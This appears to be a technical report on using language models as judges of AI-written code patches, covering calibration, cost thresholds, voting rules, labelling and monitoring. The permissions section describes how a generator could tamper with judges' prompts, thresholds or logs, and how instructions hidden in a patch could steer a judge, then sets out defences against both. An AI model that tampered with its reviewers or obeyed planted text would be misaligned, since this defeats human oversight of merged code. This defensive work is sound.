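| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 | $0.044 | 18 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | $0.095 | 1 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 (45%) | 2 | $0.120 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 | $0.023 | 5 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | $0.027 | 4 |
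| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 3 | $0.047 | 0 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 | $0.002 | 0 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | $0.004 | 0 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 4 | $0.008 | 0 |

All three models accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low effort. At high effort, Opus caught 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort and missed 1 that it had caught. The figures were 16 and 1 for Haiku; they were 12 and 3 for Sonnet, a difference that narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance.

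The best effort setting differs between models. Opus caught 11 more wrong patches at medium effort than at low, at $0.41 per extra catch. At high effort it caught one more than at medium, for $2.30. Haiku caught 7 more at high effort than at medium, at about $0.05 each, and rejected fewer correct patches. Medium is a reasonable default for Opus and high for Haiku, but a team should try each setting on its own patches.

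At low effort, Opus sometimes did almost no checking. It gave 18 of its 90 verdicts without thinking, and it accepted the patch in all 18. Twelve of those patches were correct and six were wrong. Across all the models and settings, every review without thinking ended in acceptance. A low rate of false rejections can therefore come partly from a reviewer accepting by default. A controller could require another review whenever the log shows no thinking or tool use.

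The share of wrong patches accepted may overstate the reviewers' errors. In a later analysis, Opus 5.5, which was also one of the reviewers, judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue didn't require the behavior that the failing test checked. No person checked these judgments. Without those patches, the advantage of high effort is no longer statistically clear for any of the three models, partly because only 23 wrong patches remain. Of the six patches whose issues clearly required the behavior, Opus accepted two at low effort and one at medium or high.

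Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's reviewer at different effort levels on bugs that people had already confirmed. It found many of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code. More computing mostly reduced false alarms. However, cutting the computing hurt reviews of model-written code more than reviews of human-written code, so a setting that works for human patches may be too low for a coding agent's.

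A team can also vary the effort with the patch. Cloudflare uses two agents for changes of up to ten lines, at an average of $0.20 per review, and at least seven for large changes, at an average of $1.68. Changes to security-sensitive files get the full review whatever their size. For other files, size is only a rough guide to risk, because a one-line change to a price calculation can do more damage than a hundred lines of new documentation. The team should check calibration separately at each effort setting, since a score of 20% may not mean the same thing at low and high effort.

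### Permissions

The generator must not be able to edit the judges' prompts, the controller's thresholds or the logs, because it could then get a bad patch accepted.

The simplest protection is to keep these files outside the repository, under an account that the generator can't use. But the reviewers at OpenAI and Cloudflare both take project-specific guidance from AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for AI agents that developers keep in the repository. The judges should read the version of that file from before the patch, and a person should approve any change to it. Likewise, the controller should run a protected copy of the existing tests, even if the patch changes them.

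Judges must treat all text in a patch as data, including comments, documentation, file names and anything the code prints. The judge's prompt should mark where this material begins and ends, and state that nothing inside it is an instruction. The program that builds the prompt should also remove any text from the patch that imitates those markers, as Cloudflare does with developers' descriptions of their changes. These steps reduce the risk but can't guarantee that a model will ignore instructions in the patch, so the judge should also have as little power as possible.

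A judge that only reads code needs read-only access, while one that runs code needs a disposable copy of the project, with no passwords or access keys and no network connection beyond the model's API. In *CWE-bench*, every judge works in its own copy, so nothing one judge changes can affect another. No judge needs permission to merge patches, because the controller merges them.

The controller should also log the exact patch and prompt, the model version, the effort setting, the tools used and the raw answer for each review. Shen and colleagues limited each review to $4 and 60 minutes, and no review reached either limit. A controller should still set similar limits and log any review they cut short as having no verdict.

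## Turning scores into a decision to accept or reject

A controller uses a short formula to decide whether to accept or reject a patch. The formula combines the judges' estimate of the probability that the patch will fail with the team's estimate of the harm that each kind of error would do.

### The threshold formula

Let *p* be the probability that a patch fails, C_FA the cost of a false accept and C_FR the cost of a false reject. Accepting does harm only if the patch fails, so its average cost is p × C_FA. Rejecting does harm only if the patch would have passed, so its average cost is (1 − p) × C_FR. The controller should reject when accepting would cost at least as much:

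p × C_FA ≥ (1 − p) × C_FR

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

reject when p ≥ C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR)

The formula depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other, so a team doesn't have to put an absolute value on either. The table applies the formula to a patch with a 20% chance of failing.

| Harm of a false accept, relative to a false reject | Reject at or above | Decision at 20% |
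|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Accept |
| 3 times | 25% | Accept |
| 4 times | 20% | Reject |
| 10 times | 9.1% | Reject |
| 20 times | 4.8% | Reject |

The decision on this patch changes from accept to reject when a false accept is four times as harmful as a false reject. A team that can't agree whether a false accept is ten or twenty times as harmful would therefore reject the patch either way.

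### Why costs should not change the probability

If the consequences of wrongly accepting or rejecting a patch change, only the threshold should move, because the patch's probability of failing stays the same. A score that already reflects those consequences can't be reused under a new policy, and a calibration curve fitted under one policy may be wrong under another.

Other information, such as the share of incoming patches that fail, should change the estimate. Kudum and colleagues checked this by telling the reviewers that 10% of patches fail instead of 50%, and the average estimates fell by 9 to 24 percentage points.

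Each reviewer judged the 400 evaluation patches twice, once with equal costs for a false accept and a false reject, and once with a false accept ten times as costly. The patch, the code and the monitor's card stayed the same. The change in costs should not have affected the reviewers' estimates, but the estimates changed by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 points, depending on the reviewer.

Some of this is ordinary variation between calls, which Kudum and colleagues measured on a smaller set of 40 cases per reviewer. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

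| Reviewer | Change with the policy, 400 patches | Change with the policy, 40 cases | Change when repeating the same prompt, 40 cases | Difference on the 40 cases (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.8 | 17.4 | 15.4 | 2.0 (−2.7 to 6.6) |
| Grok-4.3 | 13.6 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 3.8 (1.3 to 6.6) |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 16.9 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 6.8 (4.7 to 9.5) |
| GPT-5.5/Codex | 15.3 | 15.4 | 10.5 | 4.9 (2.9 to 6.9) |

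The policy's effect clearly exceeded ordinary variation for Grok, Mistral and GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's answers varied so much anyway that its difference could be due to chance.

The estimates also tended to fall when the team had said that a false accept would do more harm. This is unhelpful because lower estimates make acceptance more likely. In a larger controlled test, DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.5 gave estimates 7 to 10 points lower on average under the 10:1 policy, while Grok's average stayed the same.

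Mistral often repeated the prompt's limit as its estimate. When the card read CLEAR and the prompt gave the 9.1% limit, Mistral returned that number in 37 of 80 cases, compared with none of the 80 matching cases under equal costs. When the limit changed to 4.8%, it returned the new number in 18 of 40 cases. It rejected the patch every time, as the prompt required for an estimate equal to the limit. Mistral may have copied the number, or it may have chosen rejection first and then given a matching probability. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It also changed the costs and the printed limit together, so either one could have caused the shifts.

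Estimates exactly at the limit can also cause a software bug. Computers usually store decimals in binary with tiny rounding errors, and comparing the rounded values would have changed 66 of Mistral's decisions. The controller should compare the exact decimals.

### How much the 10:1 prompt lost

At 10:1, rejecting both patches for an issue loses 1 point and accepting both loses 10. The table shows the average loss per issue for three ways of deciding.

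| Reviewer | The reviewer's own decision | Threshold applied in code to its 10:1 estimate | Threshold applied in code to its equal-cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.550 | 2.400 | 1.130 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.365 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.480 | 2.440 | 1.010 |
| GPT-5.5/Codex | 3.740 | 3.530 | 1.080 |

All four reviewers did worse than a controller that rejects everything. GPT-5.5's loss of 3.74 means it accepted between 27% and 37% of the failing patches, even though its prompt told it to accept a patch only if the probability of failure was below 9.1%.

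The reviewers' estimates caused more of the loss than their failures to follow the rule. Grok, Mistral and GPT-5.5 made the decision that their own estimates required in 88% to 98% of cases, and DeepSeek did so in 74%. Every reviewer's loss fell when the same 10:1 threshold was applied to the estimates it gave under equal penalties for both kinds of error.

This improvement came almost entirely from rejecting more patches. With the equal-cost estimates, the controller accepted at most 2.25% of patches, and three of the four losses were still slightly above 1. Keeping the 10:1 policy out of the prompt prevented many bad acceptances, but it did not make the reviewers good at finding patches safe enough to merge.

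GPT-5.5 estimated risk most accurately when the prompt asked only for risk, but it had the largest loss when the prompt included the 10:1 policy. A team that picks its reviewer with a risk-only test should therefore not assume that the reviewer will also make good decisions when the prompt includes costs.

### Whether other models have the same problem

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, found a similar problem in six small models tested on cases from 20 fields, such as finance and medicine. They first asked for a probability from the evidence alone, then described the stakes and asked for both a probability and a decision. The probabilities shifted by 16 to 24 points beyond ordinary variation when the models answered directly. Between a quarter and a half of the decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer.

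Their correction for ordinary variation subtracts squares because independent random variation and a real shift add as squares. For the 40-case results of Kudum and colleagues, this correction gives an effect of about 7 to 11 points, while simple subtraction gives 2 to 7. Simple subtraction may therefore understate how much the policy changed the estimates.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. Models could answer or skip hard questions, and the penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models' average confidence hardly changed, and they kept answering almost everything. But a stable average can hide changes in individual estimates. Grok's average also didn't move under the 10:1 policy, but its individual estimates moved by 9 points or more.

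Both experiments support applying the threshold in code. On the hardest questions with high penalties, doing so improved the score of every model Wang and colleagues listed. But none of them scored above zero, the score for skipping every question. As in the code-review experiment, the threshold helped mostly by preventing risky choices.

Stronger models may need this separation less. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, worked out the thresholds models used in medical screening, a social deduction game and forecasts of experiments. Of the three models they compared in detail, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, followed its instructions most closely. It also behaved much the same whether the prompt described a threshold, costs or a bet. These tasks didn't involve code, and GPT-5.5's results show that a capable reviewer can still do badly.

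Separation could also discard useful information, because the controller gets only the model's stated probability. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) reports that a model's decisions can reflect evidence missing from that probability, though the gap was small for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder likewise found that for the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as all the remaining answers combined.

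Showing a reviewer the policy also risks making its judgment depend on the policy's wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that models judging the safety of AI agents reacted about as strongly to cosmetic rewrites of a policy as to real changes in it. Withholding the policy from the reviewer avoids this risk.

### The separated pipeline as an algorithm

The pipeline has a setup stage, which uses patches with known outcomes, and a stage that runs on each new patch.

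```
SETUP, ON LABELLED PATCHES

1. Ask the reviewer and the monitor separately for a failure
   probability. Show them no costs, limits or other scores.
2. Raise scores below .001 to .001 and lower scores above .999
   to .999. Convert every score to log-odds.
3. Fit b0, b1 and b2 by logistic regression, then freeze them.

FOR EACH NEW PATCH

4. Get and convert both scores in the same way.
5. x = b0 + b1 * reviewer_log_odds + b2 * monitor_log_odds
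6. p = 1 / (1 + exp(-x))
7. limit = C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR)
8. If a score is missing, pass the patch to a person.
   Otherwise, reject if p >= limit and accept if p < limit.
```

The regression calibrates the scores and combines them in one step. Suppose the reviewer estimates 20% and the monitor 5%, which are log-odds of −1.39 and −2.94. With invented weights of b₀ = 0.7, b₁ = 0.4 and b₂ = 0.2, *x* is −0.44 and *p* is 39%. The combined estimate is higher than both inputs because, in this example, the labelled patches showed that both judges score too low, as the study's monitor did.

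The 39% also depends on how many of the labelled patches failed. If half of them failed but only a tenth of the team's real patches fail, the odds of failure before any review are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. The controller should then divide the estimated odds by nine, which reduces 39% to about 7%. At 10:1, this changes the decision from reject to accept. The correction assumes that the judges score good and bad patches in the same way in both collections, so it is safer to use labelled patches from the team's own work.

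The prompt in step 1 should ask for little beyond the risk, because Jin and Chen found that reviewers become stricter when they also have to explain and fix the code. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, asking for both raised the false-reject rate of six reviewers from 10.6% to 16.0% and helped them catch almost no additional bugs.

If the team wants an explanation for its records, the response format should put the explanation before the probability. *RTLReviewBench* found that moving the explanation ahead of the verdict raised accuracy by an average of 8 points in three models that normally give short answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning after the verdict didn't help, because the models rarely changed a decision they had already written down. Models that reason at length before answering gained little from putting the explanation first.

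Calibration matters most for models that answer quickly. In the same benchmark, models that wrote fewer than 100 tokens (word fragments) reported near-certain confidence but got a sixth to a third of the designs wrong. Gemma 4 31B reported full confidence on 224 of 228 designs, and calibration cannot separate designs that have the same score.

### What the monitor added

Kudum and colleagues compared each reviewer alone, the monitor alone, and each reviewer combined with the monitor, using calibrated scores throughout. The loss in the table weights wrong acceptances and wrong rejections equally, and rejecting everything gives a loss of 1 per issue.

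| Reviewer | Brier score: reviewer | Monitor | Both | Loss: reviewer | Monitor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | .2496 | .2325 | .2334 | .985 | .830 | .800 |
| Grok-4.3 | .2420 | .2325 | .2328 | .860 | .830 | .820 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | .2486 | .2325 | .2336 | .910 | .830 | .850 |
| GPT-5.5/Codex | .2216 | .2325 | .2199 | .695 | .830 | .690 |

The monitor's probabilities alone had a slightly better Brier score than when combined with those of any of the three weaker reviewers, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral, so a team with this monitor would gain little from paying for them as well. GPT-5.5 was more accurate than the monitor. Combining the two improved the Brier score by only .0017 over GPT-5.5 alone, which could be chance, but the combination ranked the failing patch as riskier in 70.8% of pairs, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.5 alone.

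Adding the monitor reduced the loss by an average of .0725 per issue. GPT-5.5's share of that improvement was only .005. Even its combined version, the best in the table, made the wrong decision on about 35% of patches.

The separated pipeline's advantage over a single prompt is less clear when errors are weighted equally. When reviewers made the decision themselves in the single prompt, the loss was .965 for DeepSeek, .805 for Grok, .840 for Mistral and .705 for GPT-5.5. Only DeepSeek did much better with the pipeline. The case for separation therefore depends mainly on how the pipeline performs when the weights change.

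At 10:1, every version of the pipeline rejected every patch and lost exactly 1 per issue. The single prompts lost more, so this is an improvement, but a controller that rejected every patch without using any judges would have lost the same amount as the pipeline.

The balanced test set makes it unusually hard to justify accepting patches. At 10:1, merging a group of patches is worthwhile only if fewer than one in eleven fails. The failure rate among accepted patches falls if the judge gets better at spotting bad patches or if fewer of the incoming patches are bad. By the earlier calculation from Shen and colleagues, if about one incoming patch in six is wrong, 9.1% of the patches that Claude Opus 5.5 accepts are wrong, which is almost exactly the break-even point. With a smaller share of bad patches coming in, automatic merging would become worthwhile.

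### Updating an estimate after a warning

A team with only a WARNING or CLEAR card, or with too few labelled patches to fit a regression, can use *Bayes' rule* to update the reviewer's estimate. The calculation is the same as for the simulated cards:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how often a card appears on failing patches divided by how often it appears on passing ones. With the monitor's sensitivity of .545 and specificity of .650 on the evaluation set, the two ratios are:

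WARNING: .545 / (1 − .650) = 1.56

CLEAR: (1 − .545) / .650 = 0.70

A 20% estimate has odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A WARNING raises the odds to 0.39, a probability of 28%, and a CLEAR lowers them to 0.175, a probability of 15%. If wrongly accepting a patch is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the threshold is 50% and the controller accepts the patch whichever result the card shows. If wrongly accepting is ten times as bad, the threshold drops to 9.1% and the controller rejects the patch with either result.

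A card this weak can change a decision only when the reviewer's estimate is already close to the threshold. When the two kinds of error are weighted 10:1, a CLEAR allows acceptance only if the estimate was below 12.5%, and a WARNING causes rejection only if it was at least 6%. When the errors are weighted equally, the card matters for estimates between about 39% and 59%.

The calculation assumes that the two judges' errors are independent *given the outcome*. Among patches that fail, the monitor must be equally likely to warn whether the reviewer rated the patch as safe or risky, and the same must hold among patches that pass. If both judges react to the same suspicious line, the update counts one piece of evidence twice. If the monitor copies the reviewer, its output adds no information, and the correct likelihood ratio is 1.

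*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes this assumption as implausible for many language-model judges. Logistic regression is safer when labelled patches are available. It fits both weights together, so it gives the monitor's score less weight when the reviewer's score contains the same information.

Code should do this calculation, because the reviewers were usually less accurate at it and made different mistakes. DeepSeek and Mistral weighed WARNING against CLEAR in opposite ways, so one change to the prompt would not correct both.

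### Choosing the better of two patches

A coding agent can write several patches for one issue, so the controller may have to choose between patches as well as decide whether to accept or reject. It picks the patch with the lower risk score. Only if the scores are exactly equal does it ask for a comparison, which GPT-5.5/Codex always does. This tie-breaking comparison helped all four reviewers, including GPT-5.5/Codex, choose between two patches.

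| Reviewer | Correct choices from scores alone | With a comparison on ties | Issues with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.8% | 57.5% | 10.5% |
| Grok-4.3 | 63.5% | 66.0% | 10.0% |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 54.5% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.5/Codex | 73.5% | 76.0% | 9.0% |

GPT-5.5 had ties on 18 of the 200 issues. The comparison got 14 of them right, while a coin toss would have got 9 right on average.

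Having GPT-5.5 compare every pair gave 73.0% correct choices. This is worse than the tie method's result with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, but much better than its results with the other three reviewers. If a weak reviewer does the scoring and a strong model is available for comparisons, the team should use the strong model throughout.

Side-by-side comparisons can also depend on which patch comes first. In *RTLReviewBench*, Llama 3.3 70B changed its choice on 20 of 114 pairs when the two designs swapped places. Running each comparison in both orders would reveal these changed answers, which could then be treated as ties.

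### Veto, majority vote and escalation

Many teams will prefer a rule that needs no regression. The table adds escalation to the earlier comparison of voting rules, again with three independent reviewers that each accept 45% of bad patches and reject 6% of good ones:

| Rule | Bad patches accepted | Good patches rejected | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer can veto | 9% | 17% | None |
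| Majority vote | 43% | 1% | None |
| Escalate unless all agree | 9% | Under 0.1% | 74% of bad patches, 17% of good ones |

Escalation has the veto's low false-accept rate and very few false rejects, but it needs people. If half the incoming patches are bad, it sends them 46% of all patches.

Votes also don't show how strong the evidence is. A reviewer who estimates a 1% chance of failure and one who estimates 49% may both vote to accept. Even a unanimous vote can leave too much risk. In this example, three votes to accept reduce the chance of failure from 50% to 9.9%, which is still too high to merge at 10:1.

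A team can adjust the veto by requiring more than one objection. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge other models' feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The researchers used labelled examples to choose the threshold of four, so this rule also needed some calibration.

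The veto worked there because the judges were too lenient. The reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* mostly erred the other way and rejected many correct designs, so a veto would reject even more of them. A team needs to know whether its judges usually accept wrong code or reject correct code before it chooses a rule.

Correlated errors weaken all three rules. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, uses a formula that converts a panel into an equivalent number of independent judges:

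effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of .39 count as about 2.2 independent ones. This matches *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which found that giving better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. It also found that unanimous agreement was much weaker evidence than it appeared.

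Shu tested escalation on 3,241 solutions to short Python problems. Seven judges voted on each solution, and on 4–3 splits the controller ran 20% of the problem's tests and followed their result. These splits occurred on 16.2% of the solutions, and escalating them raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. But 370 of the panel's 569 errors occurred when at least five judges agreed, so the controller never ran tests on them. Running the same tests on every solution and ignoring the judges gave 87.6%. The tests had an advantage because they were part of the full set used to decide whether each solution was correct, but the result still supports running any available tests on every patch. Escalation on disagreement is better suited to checks that are too expensive to run on every patch, such as human review.

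*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes a risk score that can flag a case for human review even when the panel largely agrees, which helps find some of the errors that the judges share. Besides agreement, the score depends on whether small changes to the input alter the verdict and whether a judge's answer fits its usual behavior.

A controller with calibrated probabilities can escalate a patch without waiting for disagreement, whenever the loss from using a person's time is smaller than the expected loss from either automatic decision. Suppose the loss is 10 for a false accept, 1 for a false reject and 0.25 for a review by a person who always decides correctly. The controller should then accept patches with less than a 2.5% probability of being bad, reject those above 75% and send the rest to the person. The patch with a 20% estimate goes to the person because review has a loss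 of 0.25, compared with an expected loss of 0.8 for rejecting it and 2.0 for accepting it.

Good limits for this rule depend on labelled data. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a system that accepts a judge's verdict when the judge is confident and otherwise escalates the case to a stronger model. With 96 labelled examples for setting the limit, it typically escalated 32% of cases and had a 5.2% risk of error. With 384 examples, it escalated 13% and the risk fell to 2.9%. Labelling a few hundred patches could therefore save reviewers' time and prevent errors.

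## Testing the arrangement before relying on it

The controller's weights and limits come from labelled patches, so a mistake in the labels affects every later decision. A team should check its labels before it measures any judge against them.

### Labels that are too weak or too strict

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 first wrote extra tests from the issue, the official fix and the original tests, including tests for related code that no existing test ran. It then wrote subtly wrong versions of the official fix that still passed the original tests. Three models voted on whether each version was wrong, and GPT-5 wrote further tests to catch the wrong versions that the earlier tests had missed.

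The stronger tests reject 2,184 of 11,041 patches (19.8%) from the 30 top-ranked coding agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The leading agent drops to fifth place as its success rate falls from 78.8% to 62.2%. Yu and colleagues read 100 of the rejected patches and found faulty logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35. Tests for code that no test had run raised the number of tasks with a newly failing patch only from 190 to 198, while tests based on the wrong versions raised it to 251.

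Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 whose new tests were too strict because they depended on details of the official fix. They repaired these tests before counting the rejected patches, but the problems that remained account for 8 of the 11 labels that Shen and colleagues changed in their recheck.

It can be hard to tell whether a test is too strict. One issue asks for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. The official fix also converts the password to text. Twenty-five patches left out that step. They passed the original test, which used a text password, but failed a new test with a numeric one. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong, although a reader of the issue could reasonably disagree.

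With 11 of the 90 original labels wrong, a perfect reviewer would have scored only 88% against them. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the original labels slightly better at medium effort than at high effort, but correcting the labels narrowly reversed that order.

A larger uncertainty comes from the 32 patches that were counted as wrong even though their issues may not require the tested behavior. At high effort, Opus accepted 17 of them and rejected 15. If all 32 are correct, its false-accept rate falls from 45% to 35%, but its false-reject rate rises from 6% to 25%. Opus would then be too strict about as often as it is too lenient, and a team might choose a different voting rule.

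Kudum and colleagues also found problems with their labels. Besides the pair of patches with identical production code and opposite labels, they found an issue that permits a solution the test harness rejects.

Shen and colleagues warn against rechecking only the patches where the reviewer and the tests disagree, because this can only improve the reviewer's score. Suppose a reviewer disagrees with the tests on 30 of 100 patches, and a recheck shows that the reviewer was right about 10 of them. Its accuracy appears to rise from 70% to 80%, but the reviewer and the tests may both be wrong about some of the 70 patches that weren't rechecked.

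A team can prepare its own labels in four steps:

1. Collect patches for old issues that already have a merged fix, and run the tests on each patch several times. Shen and colleagues ran them three times. A test that passes on one run and fails on the next can't supply a label.
2. Strengthen the tests with wrong versions of the merged fix. This cost Yu and colleagues about $5 for each task where the new tests caught a bad patch.
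3. Have someone who hasn't seen the judges' verdicts decide whether the issue requires what each failing test checks.
4. Mark each patch good, bad or disputed, and calculate the error rates with the disputed patches counted each way.

The software that reads the test results needs checking too. Shen and colleagues' program missed failures that appear only in the summary at the end of Django's log, so they wrongly replaced three bad patches in their sample. They later had all three models review these patches at all three effort settings, and the models accepted them in all 27 reviews, so the bug had removed patches whose faults the reviewers were especially likely to miss.

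Even a correct test result doesn't show that maintainers would want the patch. If the controller will merge patches without human review, the team should also show maintainers a sample of the passing patches, without the judges' scores, and ask whether they would merge them.

### From error rates to the quality of merged code

A team can calculate the share of accepted patches that are correct from three numbers. Let *w* be the share of incoming patches that are wrong, *m* the false-accept rate and *r* the false-reject rate. Then:

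correct share of accepted patches = (1 − w)(1 − r) / [(1 − w)(1 − r) + w × m]

At high effort, Opus accepted 45.5% of wrong patches (*m*) and rejected 5.7% of correct ones (*r*). If 1,000 patches arrive and 167 are wrong, Opus would accept about 785 of the 833 correct patches and 76 of the wrong ones, so 91.2% of the patches it accepts would be correct. The table shows the same calculation for other shares of wrong patches.

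| Incoming patches that are wrong | Correct without a reviewer | Correct among accepted patches | Correct among rejected patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.0% | 97.5% | 67% |
| 16.7% | 83.3% | 91.2% | 34% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 67.5% | 9% |

The last column matters to the people who handle rejections. When half the incoming patches are wrong, a rejection is nearly always justified, but when only 5% are wrong, two out of three rejections are mistakes. The reviewer's error rates are the same in both cases, but developers could reasonably conclude that the reviewer had become worse.

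The 16.7% figure is the share of Django patches that fail the stronger tests after passing the ordinary ones. A team should likewise measure *w* at the point where patches reach the reviewer. If the reviewer sees patches before the tests run, *w* will be higher, but many of the extra bad patches may be easy to spot.

This is one reason a balanced benchmark doesn't predict performance in production. The formula can correct for the benchmark's artificial 50% failure rate, but it assumes that *m* and *r* stay the same, and they may not if the patches are different. Kudum and colleagues' paired set, for example, leaves out issues that the generator always solves and issues that it never solves. Their benchmark is better suited to comparing two setups on the same patches, which doesn't require a realistic failure rate.

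To get realistic figures, a team can run the judges on real incoming patches for a few weeks while people keep making the decisions without using the judges' scores. The team then labels a random sample of the patches. This takes more work than using a public benchmark, but it measures *w*, *m* and *r* on the kind of patches the controller will handle.

### Testing the parts separately and together

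The team should score the same held-out patches with each reviewer alone, the monitor alone and the combination, because a good result for the whole arrangement doesn't show that every part is useful. It should also compare these results with accepting every patch and with rejecting every patch.

The table shows how much Kudum and colleagues improved the Brier score by combining the scores, compared first with the reviewer alone and then with the monitor alone. Positive numbers are improvements.

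| Reviewer | Gain over the reviewer alone (95% interval) | Gain over the monitor alone | Pairs ranked correctly: reviewer alone, then combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | .0163 (.0086 to .0244) | −.0009 | 54.8%, 63.0% |
| Grok-4.3 | .0093 (.0038 to .0149) | −.0003 | 63.5%, 63.2% |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | .0150 (.0078 to .0226) | −.0011 | 54.5%, 59.5% |
| GPT-5.5/Codex | .0017 (−.0010 to .0045) | .0126 | 73.5%, 70.8% |

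A part is redundant when adding it gains almost nothing. This is the case for the monitor in the GPT-5.5 row and for the reviewer in the other three rows. The second column shows that the monitor does just as well without DeepSeek, but a team that looked only at the first column would see a clear benefit from combining them.

A redundant monitor can also look excellent when tested alone. If it copied GPT-5.5's scores exactly, it would have the same Brier score of .2216, but so would the combination, and the team would pay for a second model without gaining any accuracy. The team should therefore judge a monitor by how much it improves the combination's accuracy on patches not used to fit the weights.

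The next test is to send the same prompt several times. Kudum and colleagues did this and found that two answers can differ enough to move a patch across the controller's limit, so the team should also count how many decisions change. Averaging four calls would roughly halve the random variation at four times the cost, but it wouldn't correct a reviewer that consistently scores certain patches too low.

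For a reviewer that returns only a verdict, the team can count reversals directly. Shen and colleagues found none in their 20 repeated Opus reviews, but with so few repeats, the true rate could still be as high as 16%.

### How many patches a test needs

Opus accepted 25 of 55 wrong patches at high effort, a miss rate of 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 58% (calculated with Wilson's method for small samples). It rejected 2 of 35 correct patches, a false-reject rate of 6%, with an interval of 2% to 19%. A team that plans around 45% and 6% should check that its decisions would still make sense at the ends of both ranges.

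A team may need hundreds of bad patches to compare two versions of a reviewer. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 45% to 35%, using the usual 5% significance level. If it tests each version on a different set of patches, it needs about 375 bad patches in each set.

It needs far fewer if both versions review the same patches, because only the patches on which their verdicts differ affect the comparison. If *d* is the share of bad patches with different verdicts, the number needed for a ten-point change is roughly:

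n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − 0.01))² / 0.01

| Bad patches on which the two versions differ | Bad patches needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 75 |
| 15% | 115 |
| 20% | 155 |
| 25% | 195 |

Shen and colleagues planned their study for differences on 10% to 25% of patches. Opus's low and high effort settings differed on 25%, and its medium and high settings differed on 5%. A team won't know this figure in advance, so it's safer to plan for about 200 bad patches. If one incoming patch in six is bad, the team has to label about 1,200 patches to find them. Old issues with several failed attempts are an easier source, although their mix of patches may differ from the current one.

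These numbers hold only if each patch provides independent evidence. Patches from one repository often share the same tests and coding habits, so 200 patches from five repositories provide less evidence than 200 from a hundred. Kudum and colleagues dealt with this by *bootstrapping* whole repositories. To see how much their result varied, they recalculated it 20,000 times, each time using a new random draw of repositories with repeats allowed.

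The choice of calibration patches adds more uncertainty. Adding the monitor reduced loss on the evaluation set by an average of .073 per issue, with an interval of .029 to .117. When Kudum and colleagues also redrew the calibration repositories and refitted the weights each time, the interval widened to .025 to .129. It stayed above zero, but a team with fewer than their 320 calibration patches can expect a wider interval.

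### Checks after the judges go into service

A team can protect the calibration by pinning model versions only if the vendor offers pinned versions. Shen and colleagues used Claude models whose identifiers carry no date. They ran Sonnet and Haiku three days after Opus and couldn't rule out a change in the service in between. A team without pinned versions can send the judges the same 40 or so prompts every week and compare the scores with earlier ones. A shift clearly larger than the variation between repeated calls suggests that something has changed. This check detects small shifts much sooner in Mistral than in DeepSeek, whose scores vary more even when the model hasn't changed.

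After a known model update, the team should rerun the full labelled set before the new version affects any decision. The update may also change how much work the model does at a given effort setting, so the old setting may no longer be the best choice. Rerunning the same set won't detect changes in the incoming patches, such as those caused by a new generator. The set also becomes less useful each time someone adjusts a prompt to do better on it, so the team should keep some labelled patches out of prompt tuning and add new ones regularly.

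*Planted faults* are bad patches that the team mixes with real ones to test whether the judges catch them. The method of Yu and colleagues is a good way to make them, because each fault is relevant to the issue and gets past the existing tests. A person should confirm that each patch is really wrong, and the controller must block it from merging even if the judges approve it. The team can also plant patches it knows to be good, to measure false rejects. Planted faults cover only the kinds of mistake someone thought to include, and they may be too easy to catch, as the artificial bugs in *RTLReviewBench* were.

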